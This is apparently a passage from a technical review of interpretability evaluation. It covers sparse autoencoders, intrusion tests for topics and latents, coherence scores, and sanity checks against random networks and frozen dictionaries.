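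The dictionaries have also grown much larger. The largest NNSE model had 1,000 directions for input vectors of 2,000 numbers, so it was not overcomplete. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 latents for activations of 512 numbers. *Scaling Monosemanticity* went up to 33.6 million latents, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. That total overstates how many were useful, since about 65% were inactive on a sample of ten million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million that were active. But concepts that were rarer in the data generally needed a larger dictionary before a latent for them appeared.

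A fast encoder made this scale practical. In their GPT-2 experiment, O'Neill and colleagues ran 100 steps of sparse coding for each batch of activations, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs only one pass.

### Explaining a model and testing causes

Murphy and colleagues wanted to describe what words mean to people, so they tested their embeddings against human judgements, behaviour and brain recordings. A sparse autoencoder describes the internal state of a trained model, so researchers also need to know whether the model uses a given latent. They can test this by changing the latent and running the remaining layers, as in the experiment that set the Arabic latent to zero.

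Bricken and colleagues point out that the autoencoder's loss measures only how well it rebuilds activations and how sparse the codes are. Training never uses a latent's effect on the model's output. So if a label based on the texts that activate a latent also predicts what happens when someone changes the latent, that is evidence for the label from something the autoencoder was not trained on.

The latent for errors in code passed such a test in both directions. When *Scaling Monosemanticity* clamped it to a high value, Claude produced an error message for a correct program. With the latent clamped to a strongly negative value, Claude gave the output that a faulty program would have produced without its bug. Another latent is active on functions that add numbers, including functions that only call another function that adds. With this latent clamped to five times its maximum, Claude evaluated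 a function that multiplies 1 by 2, answered 3, and explained that the function returns the sum.

These interventions show that the directions can cause the predicted behaviour. They are weaker evidence of what the latents do in ordinary use, because the researchers set the latents to values several times higher than any they had observed. For the addition latent, there is also some evidence from ordinary use. When Claude ran code that did contain an addition, this latent was among the ten with the largest estimated influence on the answer.

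## How can one test whether people understand a dimension?

If people understand what the top words of a dimension have in common, they should notice a word that doesn't belong. Chang and colleagues based the word intrusion test on this idea, and later researchers applied versions of it to word embeddings and sparse autoencoders. The test gives every dimension a score, so nobody has to rely on a few printed examples. But it only measures whether people can tell a dimension's words from other words, which they can sometimes do without understanding the dimension.

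### Word intrusion

Chang and colleagues built each item from a topic's five most probable words and one intruder. They chose an intruder with a low probability in that topic, so that it was less likely to fit by accident, and a high probability in some other topic, so that people would not reject it merely for being rare. Most people pick "apple" from the shuffled set "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but they can only guess at the intruder in "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire".

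The score of a topic, which they called model precision, is the share of people who find the intruder:

MP = (1/S) · Σₛ 1(iₛ = w)

Here S is the number of people, w is the intruder and iₛ is the word person s chose. The function 1(…) equals 1 if the choice is right and 0 otherwise. If six out of eight people find the intruder, the topic scores 0.75. Random guessing scores 0.17 on average.

*Reading Tea Leaves* fitted pLSI, LDA and the correlated topic model (CTM) with 50, 100 and 150 topics to two collections, 8,447 articles from the *New York Times* and 10,000 from Wikipedia. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged the topics. Eight workers did each job, which had ten items and paid 7 to 15 cents.

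Before fitting the models, the researchers removed all proper nouns, because early trials had required too much encyclopedic knowledge from workers. The scores therefore apply to tidier topics than many users see. This step would have removed "Haiti" and the names of two Haitian leaders from the "Education" topic that Blei and colleagues published.

In the *New York Times* data, the topic "artist, exhibition, gallery, museum, painting" scored high. "Committee, legislation, proposal, republican, taxis" scored low because seven of the eight workers chose "taxis", which was one of the topic's own words. At most one worker found the real intruder, fewer than guessing would produce, even though the workers almost all agreed. A low score can therefore mean that a topic has no theme, or that it has a clear theme and one word that doesn't fit.

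### Topic intrusion

A topic model also assigns topics to documents, and Chang and colleagues designed a second test for this. Workers read a document's title and first few sentences, then saw four topics, each represented by eight words. Three were the document's most probable topics, and the fourth was an intruder chosen at random from its improbable ones. The score is the topic log odds:

TLO = (1/S) · Σₛ [ log θ(intruder) − log θ(choice of person s) ]

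Here θ is the proportion of the document that the model assigns to a topic. A person who finds the intruder adds zero, which is the highest possible score. Any other choice usually adds a negative number, which is further below zero the more strongly the model associates the chosen topic with the document. The Wikipedia article "Lindy Hop", about a dance, scored well, while "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce, scored badly.

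This score depends on the model's confidence as well as on people's answers. Suppose half the workers find the intruder and half choose a topic with a proportion of 0.15. The score is −1.35 if the intruder's proportion is 0.01, but −2.51 if it is 0.001. *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017) repeated the test with five topic models and 100 documents from each of two collections. It also reported the share of annotators who found the intruder, which doesn't depend on the model's confidence in this way.

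### Better predictions, worse topics

At the time, researchers usually compared topic models by held-out likelihood, the probability a model assigns to the words in documents it was not trained on. Chang and colleagues set aside a fifth of each collection to measure it. The table shows the average log probability per word, and values closer to zero are better.

| collection | topics | LDA | CTM | pLSI |
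|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 50 | −7.321 | −7.334 | −7.338 |
| *New York Times* | 100 | −7.276 | −7.265 | −7.283 |
| *New York Times* | 150 | −7.248 | −7.247 | −7.238 |
| Wikipedia | 50 | −7.526 | −7.533 | −7.538 |
| Wikipedia | 100 | −7.463 | −7.439 | −7.475 |
| Wikipedia | 150 | −7.427 | −7.387 | −7.436 |

The CTM came first in three of the six settings, and in five of six on a related measure, the average position of a document's actual words when the model ranks the whole vocabulary by probability. Yet people generally did worst with the CTM's topics on both intrusion tests, and LDA usually had the highest model precision. Across all the models, higher likelihood tended to go with lower precision, partly because models with more topics predicted unseen text better but had finer topics that were harder for people.

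This is good evidence that likelihood is a poor guide to readability, but weaker evidence that better prediction makes topics less readable, because the differences in likelihood are small. The gap between the CTM and LDA was largest with 150 topics on Wikipedia, where the CTM gave each word a probability about 4% higher on average.

Chang and colleagues also pointed out that the CTM's low precision may partly reflect harder items. The CTM models which topics occur together, so the intruder may come from a topic closely related to the one under test. A word about disease is hard to spot among words about genetics, even if both topics are clear. This explanation fits the topic intrusion results less well, because the intruder in that task was a topic with a low probability in the document. But the CTM could have scored lower on that task because its estimates of the topic proportions were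 more confident.

### Finding the intruder without the theme

Murphy and colleagues used word intrusion to compare NNSE with SVD, and NNSE's dimensions scored far higher. They printed one of their items:

bathroom, closet, attic, balcony, quickly, toilet

The intruder is "quickly", and the other words name parts of a house, but "quickly" is also the only adverb. If we replace the house words with unrelated nouns, as in "treaty, spoon, volcano, tenor, quickly, invoice", the theme disappears but the intruder is just as easy to find. A correct answer to the original item is therefore little evidence that the worker recognised the theme.

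The method for choosing intruders allowed this shortcut. An intruder had to rank in the bottom half of the dimension being tested and in the top tenth of another, but neither condition restricted its part of speech. We can't tell from one item how often people used the shortcut.

Instructions only partly prevent workers from using grammar to spot the intruder. Chang and colleagues told workers to focus on meaning and ignore syntax and spelling, and *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) told its workers not to use a word's grammatical function. But a worker who ignores the instruction gives the same answer as one who follows it, so we can't tell them apart from the scores. Choosing an intruder with the same part of speech as the top words would be safer.

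The way researchers count answers also affects the scores. Murphy and colleagues asked three workers about each item and took the majority answer. If each worker has an 80% chance of finding the intruder, at least two of the three will find it 90% of the time. If each has a 30% chance, the figure falls to 22%. Majority voting therefore exaggerates the difference between good and bad dimensions, and its scores cannot be compared directly with the average precision of a topic model.

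Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, removed a different shortcut by requiring the intruder to be about as frequent in the collection as the topic's top words, so that people could not pick it out as the only common or rare word. The collection was 16,917 articles on the philosophy of science, and the annotators were philosophy students with training in the subject. Their training matters because a reader who doesn't know the vocabulary may fail to find the intruder even in a coherent topic. But the intruder could still be an adverb among nouns, which people could spot by its part of speech.

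A single intruder can also make a meaningless topic look good by luck. *In Search of Coherence and Consensus* (Morstatter and Liu, 2018) included control topics made of random words. Most had low precision, but "maps, resource, visual, manifestation, seem" scored nearly as well as a typical topic built to be clear, because its intruder happened to be "can". Workers mostly chose "can" or "seem", and "can" counted as correct.

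The opposite problem is that a topic can get a perfect score despite containing a bad word. In an earlier paper, *A Novel Measure for Coherence in Statistical Topic Models*, Morstatter and Liu (2016) asked workers to choose two words that did not belong, although there was only one intruder. The second choices should scatter if the topic is coherent and concentrate on one word if it contains a misfit. The score is the entropy of the choices among the topic's own words, which rises as those choices spread more evenly.

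Both topics in the table had a perfect precision score.

| top words | intruder | spread of second choices |
|---|---|---|
| canada, canadian, north, ontario, http | shipping | 0.20 |
| railway, station, road, line, route | anagarika | 0.95 |

In the first topic, the popular second choice was presumably "http". Over 185 topics, the new score had a correlation of only 0.09 with model precision. It can't replace model precision, because people's second choices are also scattered for random topics. Morstatter and Liu concluded from their later experiments that high precision is necessary for a good topic but not sufficient.

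### The police line-up

A dimension can have a clear theme and still be wrong for a particular word, as with the opera atom that Arora and colleagues found for "tie". Word intrusion would not reveal such a mistake. They devised a test called the police line-up to check whether a word has the right atoms.

They took 200 words with several meanings and their 704 senses from WordNet, a dictionary database. College students represented each sense by eight related words, which they collected from WordNet and online dictionaries. The test presents a word with a mixture of its own senses and senses of other words, and a person or program has to identify the word's own senses. For "bat", one line-up of six senses included these four:

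- navigate, nocturnal, mouse, wing, cave, sonic, fly, dark
- used, hitting, ball, game, match, cricket, play, baseball
- whereby, legal, court, law, lawyer, suit, bill, judge
- loose, ends, two, loops, shoelaces, tie, rope, string

The first two belong to "bat", and the others are distractors. The program compares each sense with the word's atoms and the word's own vector, then returns the senses with the highest scores. It needs the word's vector because about 2,000 atoms are too few to separate all the senses in a dictionary.

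When the program picked four senses from a line-up of 20, 65% of its picks were correct, and it found 75% of the true senses. Random picks would give about 18% and 20%. Arora and colleagues also gave the test to graduate students in science and engineering, and the program did about as well as the non-native English speakers among them. When the researchers replaced their own vectors with a 300-dimensional version of NNSE, the program's two scores fell by 25 and 28 points.

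Unlike word intrusion, the line-up has an external standard, the dictionary. But the people who take it never see the atoms, and their results serve as a benchmark for the program. The test therefore measures how well the method recovers word senses and does not show whether people understand the atoms.

### Intruder sentences for sparse autoencoders

Many latents are active on several tokens in the same passage, which a list of single words can't show. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, therefore replaced the words in the intrusion test with passages of 32 tokens. Each item takes four steps:

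1. Sort the latent's activations by strength, divide them into ten equal groups, or deciles, and pick one decile.
2. Draw four passages in which the latent is active at that strength, and highlight the tokens on which it is active.
3. Draw an intruder from passages that activate other latents but not this one. Highlight random tokens in it, about as many as in the other passages.
4. Shuffle the five passages and ask which one is the intruder.

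The score of a latent is the share of correct answers, averaged over the deciles. Guessing gives 20%.

The researchers tested 56 latents from four autoencoders trained on SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. They acted as the human judges themselves, usually with 10 to 20 items per latent, and found the intruder 65% of the time. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise the intruder, they recognised it in 56% of the items. Their accuracy was above 80% for a third of the latents and below 30% for one in seven.

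They also gave the task to a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5. Its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.85, although they tended to be slightly lower. In the final version of the paper, Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested 105 latents, and the results hardly changed. Human accuracy was 64%, and the correlation was 0.83.

The human figure is less certain because the researchers rated the items themselves. They knew how the items were made and how latents tend to behave, whereas the topic model studies had used paid strangers or students. Two raters agreed closely on a smaller set of 40 latents, with a correlation of 0.87, though they saw only three to five items for each. The agreement suggests that the scores don't depend much on which of the two did the rating, but it doesn't show how well an outsider would do.

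The new version fixes several weaknesses of word intrusion. Each latent has many items with different intruders, so its score no longer depends on a single intruder. The test also avoids written explanations. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues found that the scores of such explanations depend heavily on how researchers produce and grade them. The new test's scores for individual latents are still rough. For a latent with a true accuracy of 65%, 15 items give a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

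Testing across activation deciles is the largest improvement, because top words and top passages show a dimension or latent only at its strongest and leave out most of its activity. Human accuracy was 78% in the highest deciles. It was lower for weak activations but still well above chance. Many latents therefore keep a recognisable theme even when they are barely active.

Paulo and Belrose then tested whether that theme stays the same across activation strengths. In this variant, all five passages activate the same latent, but one comes from a different activation decile, and the language model Llama 3.1 70B has to find it. If a latent marked only the presence of one concept, strong and weak passages would look alike, and accuracy would stay near the 20% expected by chance. With four passages from the highest decile and one from the lowest, Llama found the odd one 51% of the time. With the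 deciles reversed, it was right only about 13% of the time, perhaps because the strong passage looked like a typical example and one of the weak ones looked out of place. Paulo and Belrose concluded that most latents do not stand for a single concept that is either present or absent. A label based only on the strongest examples may therefore be wrong for the weaker ones.

The problem with "quickly" can recur in a new form. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, gave a language model the same kind of test for 141 latents of a model that predicts protein structures, using stretches of protein with some amino acids highlighted as the passages. The language model was right 34.3% of the time, and a simple rule that compared only which amino acids were highlighted was right 36.3% of the time. Of the 17 latents that passed with the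 language model, 16 also passed with the rule.

The test's design partly caused this, because the prompt told the language model to start from the identity of the amino acids. A preference for one amino acid is also a real, interpretable property. But the scores give little evidence that the latents reflect anything about a protein's structure or function. Jedryszek and Crook recommend choosing intruders with the same amino acid highlighted as in the other examples. For a language model, the equivalent would be to test a latent for river banks with an intruder that highlights "bank" in a passage about mortgages.

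### Usefulness, causes and coverage

A latent can be easy to interpret without being useful. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared the interpretability scores of whole autoencoders with how well they steered a language model, and found a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of about 0.30. For two autoencoders picked at random, the more interpretable one steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest autoencoders and sometimes reversed when more latents were active at once.

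Intruder detection also can't show whether the language model uses a latent, because the test doesn't involve changing the latent and observing the output. Paulo and Belrose call explanation-based scores "entirely correlational" for this reason, and their own test is too. The title of Heap et al. (2026), *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, states a troubling result for explanation-based scores. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the input tokens, so a latent can respond to a recognisable kind of text. The design of intruder detection doesn't rule out the same problem. Heap et al. recommend routinely comparing trained models with randomised ones.

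Intrusion scores don't measure completeness, because each covers only one latent. An autoencoder with clear latents could get an excellent average even if it reconstructed its activations badly. The test also covers only passages where a latent is active, so a latent that responded to only half of all Arabic text would pass as easily as one that responded to all of it. Topic intrusion has a similar gap, since a document can pass with three suitable topics even if the model has no topic for its main subject.

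Intrusion also doesn't reveal duplicates, because ten latents with the same theme could all pass. Prouteau and colleagues designed a test for duplicate topics in topic models. They showed annotators eight words and asked whether these came from one topic or two. Half of the items contained the top eight words of a single topic, and the other half combined the top four words of two topics. They made the test harder by pairing each topic with the one most similar to it. Across six kinds of topic model and 2,335 judgements, the results broadly agreed with an automatic measure of how few top words the topics share. Word intrusion results, by contrast, did not always agree with automatic coherence scores.

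## Can automatic scores replace human judgement?

Automatic scores can tell clear topics and latents from muddled ones. They are unreliable for choosing between two good methods, and a high average score does not show that latents stand for anything the model has learned. Researchers use them because paying people to judge millions of latents would be too expensive. To score topics, researchers count how often a topic's words occur together. To score latents, a language model writes an explanation of each one, and a test then measures how well the explanation predicts the latent's activity.

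### Scoring a topic by its word pairs

A coherence score measures how closely related the top words of a topic are. The most common one is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which divides the PMI of two words by the negative logarithm of their joint probability:

NPMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / ( P(a) · P(b) ) ] / −log P(a, b)

The probabilities come from a reference corpus, a large collection of text such as Wikipedia. P(a, b) is usually the share of ten-word windows that contain both words. NPMI is 1 for two words that only occur together, 0 for words that occur together as often as expected by chance, and −1 for words that never occur together. A topic's score is the average NPMI over all pairs of its top words, or 45 pairs for ten words.

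The table shows two pairs with invented frequencies and logarithms to base 10. The base affects PMI but cancels out in NPMI.

| pair | windows with each word | windows with both | PMI | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| album, song | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.33 |
| spore, hyphae | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 3 | 0.60 |

In both pairs, a window that contains one word has a one in ten chance of containing the other. Yet PMI is three times as high for the rare pair, and NPMI is nearly twice as high. Normalising reduces the advantage of rare words but does not remove it.

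Rare words also receive a smaller penalty than common ones when they never appear together. Lim and Lauw (2024), in *Aligning Human and Computational Coherence Evaluations*, point out that programs add a tiny constant, 10⁻¹², to the joint probability to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. With this constant, two words as common as "album" and "song" would score −0.67 instead of −1 if they never appeared together, and two words as rare as "spore" and "hyphae" would score −0.33.

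### Early agreement with people

Newman, Lau and colleagues (2010), in *Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence*, asked people to rate topics from news articles and books on a scale from 1 to 3. Everyone gave the top mark to "space, earth, moon, science, scientist" and the bottom mark to "king, bond, berry, bill, ray". Of the 15 automatic measures they then tried on the news topics, plain PMI from Wikipedia had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the human ratings, almost the same as the agreement between raters (0.79). The best WordNet measure reached 0.38.

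Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014), in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, introduced the normalised version, NPMI, to this task. They reused the topics of Chang and colleagues and gathered about eight ratings per topic. The table shows how well NPMI correlates with the ratings and, for comparison, how well one rater agrees with the others.

| | Wikipedia | *New York Times* |
|---|---|---|
| NPMI, averages of whole models | 0.90 | 0.98 |
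| NPMI, single topics | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| one person, single topics | 0.62 | 0.63 |

For a single topic, NPMI predicted the average rating at least as well as one person did. It did worse than people at predicting word intrusion results, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.63, compared with 0.74 and 0.77 between two groups of people. The very high figures for whole models are weaker evidence, because averaging over 50 or more topics cancels out many errors and each figure is based on only nine models.

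Normalisation mattered most on the Wikipedia topics, where plain PMI had a correlation of only 0.49 with human judgement at the level of whole models. Lau and colleagues traced this to word frequency. People gave full marks to both "album, band, music, release, song" and "cell, hormone, insulin, muscle, receptor". On a scale from 0 to 1, PMI gave the music topic 0.37 and the hormone topic 0.61, while NPMI gave them 0.56 and 0.59.

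### Where coherence scores and people part

Developers of topic models came to rely on these scores alone. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* surveyed 40 papers on neural topic models. All 40 claimed better coherence than earlier models, but none included a systematic human evaluation, and only about a quarter said which reference corpus they used. The studies that had validated NPMI used older models such as LDA. Doogan and Buntine (2021), in *Topic Model or Topic Twaddle?*, also warned that coherence measures made for older models may not suit newer ones.

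To test this, the survey's researchers compared LDA with two neural models, the Dirichlet variational autoencoder (D-VAE) and the embedded topic model, which builds on word embeddings. They tried 164 settings for each model and kept the version of each with the highest NPMI. Each model produced 50 topics from Wikipedia and 50 from the *New York Times*, and at least 15 crowd workers per topic rated the topics or did a word intrusion task.

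D-VAE scored clearly highest on NPMI, with LDA second. The differences were much smaller in the human evaluations, where D-VAE did better in word intrusion but LDA got higher ratings. The rank correlation between NPMI and the human scores for individual topics ranged from 0.27 to 0.48, depending on the task, the collection and which of two large reference corpora the counts came from.

The researchers also estimated how often a coherence score would mislead someone comparing models. They repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics and treated them as the output of two models. Between 31% and 48% of the significant differences in NPMI did not appear in the human scores. For C_v, another coherence score, the lowest rate was still 19%.

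Individual topics suggest why. The table shows four from the *New York Times*, with some of their top words.

| top words | NPMI | rating (1 to 3) | workers who found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, uninsured | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
| city, mayor, state, new_york, officials | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

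The abbreviations in the first topic mean little to most readers, but they constantly appear side by side in company results. The second topic makes sense to someone who knows that the newspaper prints property listings. "Medicaid" and "uninsured" are plainly related but may not often appear within the same ten words. Workers knew the words in LDA's topics over 90% of the time, but those in D-VAE's only 70% of the time. Topics with higher NPMI tended to have less familiar words, as one would expect from a score that favours rare words. When the researchers discarded answers from workers who did not know the words, D-VAE's human scores rose, but the automatic scores still exaggerated the differences between models.

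The choice of topics may also partly explain the low correlations. All three models had been tuned for high NPMI, which left few bad topics for a score to detect. Lim and Lauw instead sampled 800 sets of words directly from large collections, without a topic model, so that the sets ranged from coherent to incoherent. NPMI and similar scores correlated moderately to well with the judgements of forty participants, especially when the counts came from general text. One of the eight groups of participants hardly agreed with the scores, and the researchers linked such differences to how well participants said they knew English. Coherence scores are thus reasonable for filtering out bad topics, but poor for comparing models that people find about equally clear.

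### Scoring an explanation of a latent

Lim and Lauw also proposed coherence scores for mechanistic interpretability, having earlier described single neurons of a transformer by lists of words. Most researchers took another route, because the activity of a latent often depends on context that a list of words leaves out. In 2023, Bills and colleagues introduced a procedure for neurons that others soon applied to latents:

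1. Show a language model passages in which the latent is active, and ask it to explain what they have in common.
2. Give a language model the explanation and some new passages, and have it predict the latent's activation on every token.
3. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

This test, called simulation, takes a lot of compute. In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI published two tests that need less, which Paulo and colleagues also presented in a paper that year. In detection, the scoring model reads whole passages and picks those in which the latent should be active. In fuzzing, every passage has some tokens highlighted, and the model picks the passages in which the highlighted tokens activate the latent. Both tests draw passages from all ten deciles of activation strength.

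EleutherAI used 50 correct and 20 incorrect examples per latent. A scoring model that accepted every example would be right 71% of the time, so the group reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on correct examples and the accuracy on incorrect ones. Such a model would have a balanced accuracy of 50%. Averaged over the two tests, balanced accuracy correlated with the simulation score at 0.61. Explaining and scoring 1.5 million latents of GPT-2 would have cost about $1,300 with an open model and roughly $200,000 with earlier methods.

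The three tests reward different things, and an incomplete explanation can do well on each of them.

| test | what the scoring model predicts | what an explanation can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| simulation | the activation on each token | the context a token needs |
| detection | which passages activate the latent | the tokens it is active on |
| fuzzing | whether the right tokens are highlighted | the context a token needs |

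A latent might be active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" would be too broad, but its simulation score would barely drop unless the test passages included phrases such as "bus stop", which random passages rarely do. Fuzzing is also likely to miss the error, because its incorrect examples highlight random tokens, which are seldom "stop". EleutherAI proposed taking counterexamples from latents with similar directions instead. The group also asked a language model to write new passages from each explanation. For many explanations, these passages did not activate the latent, possibly because the explanations were too broad.

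The scoring model can fail too. In the group's fuzzing test, it was very poor at rejecting passages with the wrong tokens highlighted, so the errors were not all due to the explanations.

Some latents get a low score even though it is clear what they do. One latent in Pythia is active on various function words and punctuation marks with no visible pattern, but it makes the model more likely to write "her" or "she" next. An explanation of this effect earns no credit on a test that uses explanations to predict a latent's activity from the text.

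### A network that has learned nothing

EleutherAI checked its scores against random explanations, which shows whether the explanation matters. A different control is to replace the language model with one that has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues had done this in 2023 with a one-layer transformer, and there the scores separated the trained network from the random one. Heap et al. repeated the comparison, first released in 2025, on larger models of the Pythia family, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders on the trained models and on four altered versions:

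- The model at step 0, with the random weights it had before training.
- The trained model with every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance.
- The same replacement, but with the trained input and output embeddings left in place.
- The trained model with fresh noise in place of each token's input embedding, so that a word gets a different vector every time it occurs.

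Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 latents from each autoencoder and was then used to run the fuzzing test. The score was the probability of ranking a correct example above an incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5. On the largest model, the results for all three random networks overlapped with those for the trained one. Only the version with fresh noise scored close to 0.5. Measures of how well the autoencoders rebuilt the activations followed a broadly similar pattern.

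The version with fresh noise shows what the random networks retain. They give each token a fixed input vector, so traces of the token's identity can survive through many layers of random weights. Suppose the inputs have a sparse code, x = zD. Multiplying by any matrix W gives

xW = z(DW)

A random linear step changes the directions but not the code z, so an autoencoder can find the same sparse structure after the step as before it. Transformers also have nonlinear steps, but in small simulations Heap et al. found that a random two-layer network could even make its inputs easier to describe with a sparse code.

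One latent from layer 20 of a fully randomised network activates most strongly on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and the name of a lighting company. The researchers used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over tokens. Entropy is 0 bits for a latent active on one token and 3 bits for one equally active on eight. It rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the random networks it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. For the largest model, only the trained network had latents that were active on many different tokens and still matched their explanations well.

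The scores do not always overlap. The random versions of the 70-million-parameter model scored relatively low. Karvonen and colleagues had also found that autoencoders trained on a chess-playing transformer recovered facts about the game much better than those trained on a random one. Heap et al. suggest that language differs from chess because its concepts tend to be rare and tied to particular words, while a useful chess concept need not be rare.

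### A dictionary of random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and restricted the autoencoder instead. They used three baselines:

- **Frozen Decoder.** The dictionary directions keep their random starting values, and the encoder learns as usual.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder.** Each direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.
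- **Frozen Encoder.** The encoder directions stay random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

In the headline results, the baselines score 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The interpretability score is GPT-4o mini's accuracy in a detection test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages. The probing score uses only the best latent. Guessing would score 0.5 on both of these measures.

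Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact without altering others. For example, to make the model place Paris in Japan, researchers copy some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", then check that the model still gives French as the language spoken in Paris. A separate training step determines which latents to copy. The score averages success at changing the target fact and at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5.

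The headline figures come from different baselines, none of which reached them all. The table gives results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at a time. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the autoencoder reconstructs.

| | explained variance | probing | causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
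| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The Frozen Decoder comes close to the trained autoencoder in probing but is only slightly better than a useless edit in causal editing. The Soft-Frozen Decoder matches the trained autoencoder in causal editing but does worse in probing. Across all models and layers, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 causal editing comparisons. The baselines are therefore surprisingly good, but most do not fully match the trained autoencoders.

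The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can have a component of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a latent can start out almost unrelated to a feature and reach a cosine of about 0.6 with it while still satisfying the constraint. Korznikov and colleagues partly answer this objection by testing a stricter minimum cosine of 0.95, which leaves room for a component of 0.31. Probing scores fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and causal editing scores from 0.73 to 0.68.

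The interpretability result needs a similar qualification because a detection test depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. In the two baselines with a restricted decoder, the encoder can still learn freely. The Soft-Frozen Decoder's score of 0.88 therefore shows that latents can respond to recognisable kinds of text even when their directions are not freely learned. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. But a random encoder with tens of thousands of latents will still produce thousands that look interpretable, so selected examples are weak evidence for a method.

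### A test with known features

Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations by adding up random directions. They used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time on average. They trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time, and looked for the latent closest to each true feature.

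When all features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. The other three kinds (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, which chooses the largest activations across a whole batch instead of for each item, matched 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine above 0.8. Since TopK succeeded, the data contained enough information to find the features, so the other three failed because of their training methods.

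Real features probably differ greatly in how often they occur. When frequencies spanned more than four orders of magnitude, all four kinds of dictionary explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. The features they found were nearly all among the most frequent. An overcomplete dictionary can evidently reconstruct data well without recovering most of the true features.

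These percentages may not apply to language models. The artificial features occur independently, and they are packed more densely, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions compared with 160 latents in Gemma's 2,304. TopK's advantage also did not carry over to real activations, where its frozen baselines were about as competitive as those of the other kinds.

### What a high score on a random network refutes

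The random controls show that a high average score does not establish, as is often assumed, that an autoencoder has found features the model learned and uses. They don't show that the latents of trained models are meaningless. Heap et al. say that autoencoders may capture more in a trained transformer than in a random one, and Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of evaluation, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

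An explanation of a latent in a random network can be correct. If the latent responds to "Stark", an explanation to that effect should score well, but the score isn't evidence about learning. Comparing a trained model's score with that of a randomised copy would at least show how much of the score the tokens alone can account for.

Random networks are less of a problem for experiments that change a latent and observe the output. A random transformer produces noise regardless of the intervention, so it cannot reproduce the finding that switching off the Arabic latent made Arabic text harder to predict. Random dictionaries are a more relevant control for these experiments because they are applied to a working model. The causal editing results suggest that an intervention can succeed through a well-chosen combination of many imperfect directions, so its success is little evidence about any one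 of them.

Older research offers partial precedents for these controls. Morstatter and Liu mixed topics made of random words into their human tests, and *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* included 16 artificial bad topics, which workers correctly rated lower. Such topics test the judges, but not the method that produces the real topics. Murphy and colleagues compared NNSE with SVD, and Subramanian and colleagues compared *SPINE* with the vectors it started from. These comparisons show which method gives clearer dimensions, but not how clear the dimensions would be if the vectors meant nothing. Heap et al. applied sparse autoencoders to both GloVe vectors and Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance. The GloVe vectors were easier to reconstruct from a sparse code than the noise was, but the gap was smaller than for artificial data made from known sparse features. They did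 not test whether the latents were readable.

Word intrusion gives the older methods some protection against the problem seen with random transformers. A latent that responds to one token in many passages can get an excellent explanation score. If a dimension of a word embedding responded to only one word, its other top words would be unrelated, and people would have trouble finding the intruder.

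## Does interpretability cost performance?

Interpretability can hurt performance, but the kind and size of the drawback depend on the method. An interpretable code may fail to reconstruct part of the original vectors, do worse on a practical task, or need more dimensions to do equally well. For word embeddings, the main drawback was the extra dimensions. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can have all three drawbacks, and simpler methods usually beat them when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or control. SAEs are more promising for finding concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

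### Embeddings built from counts

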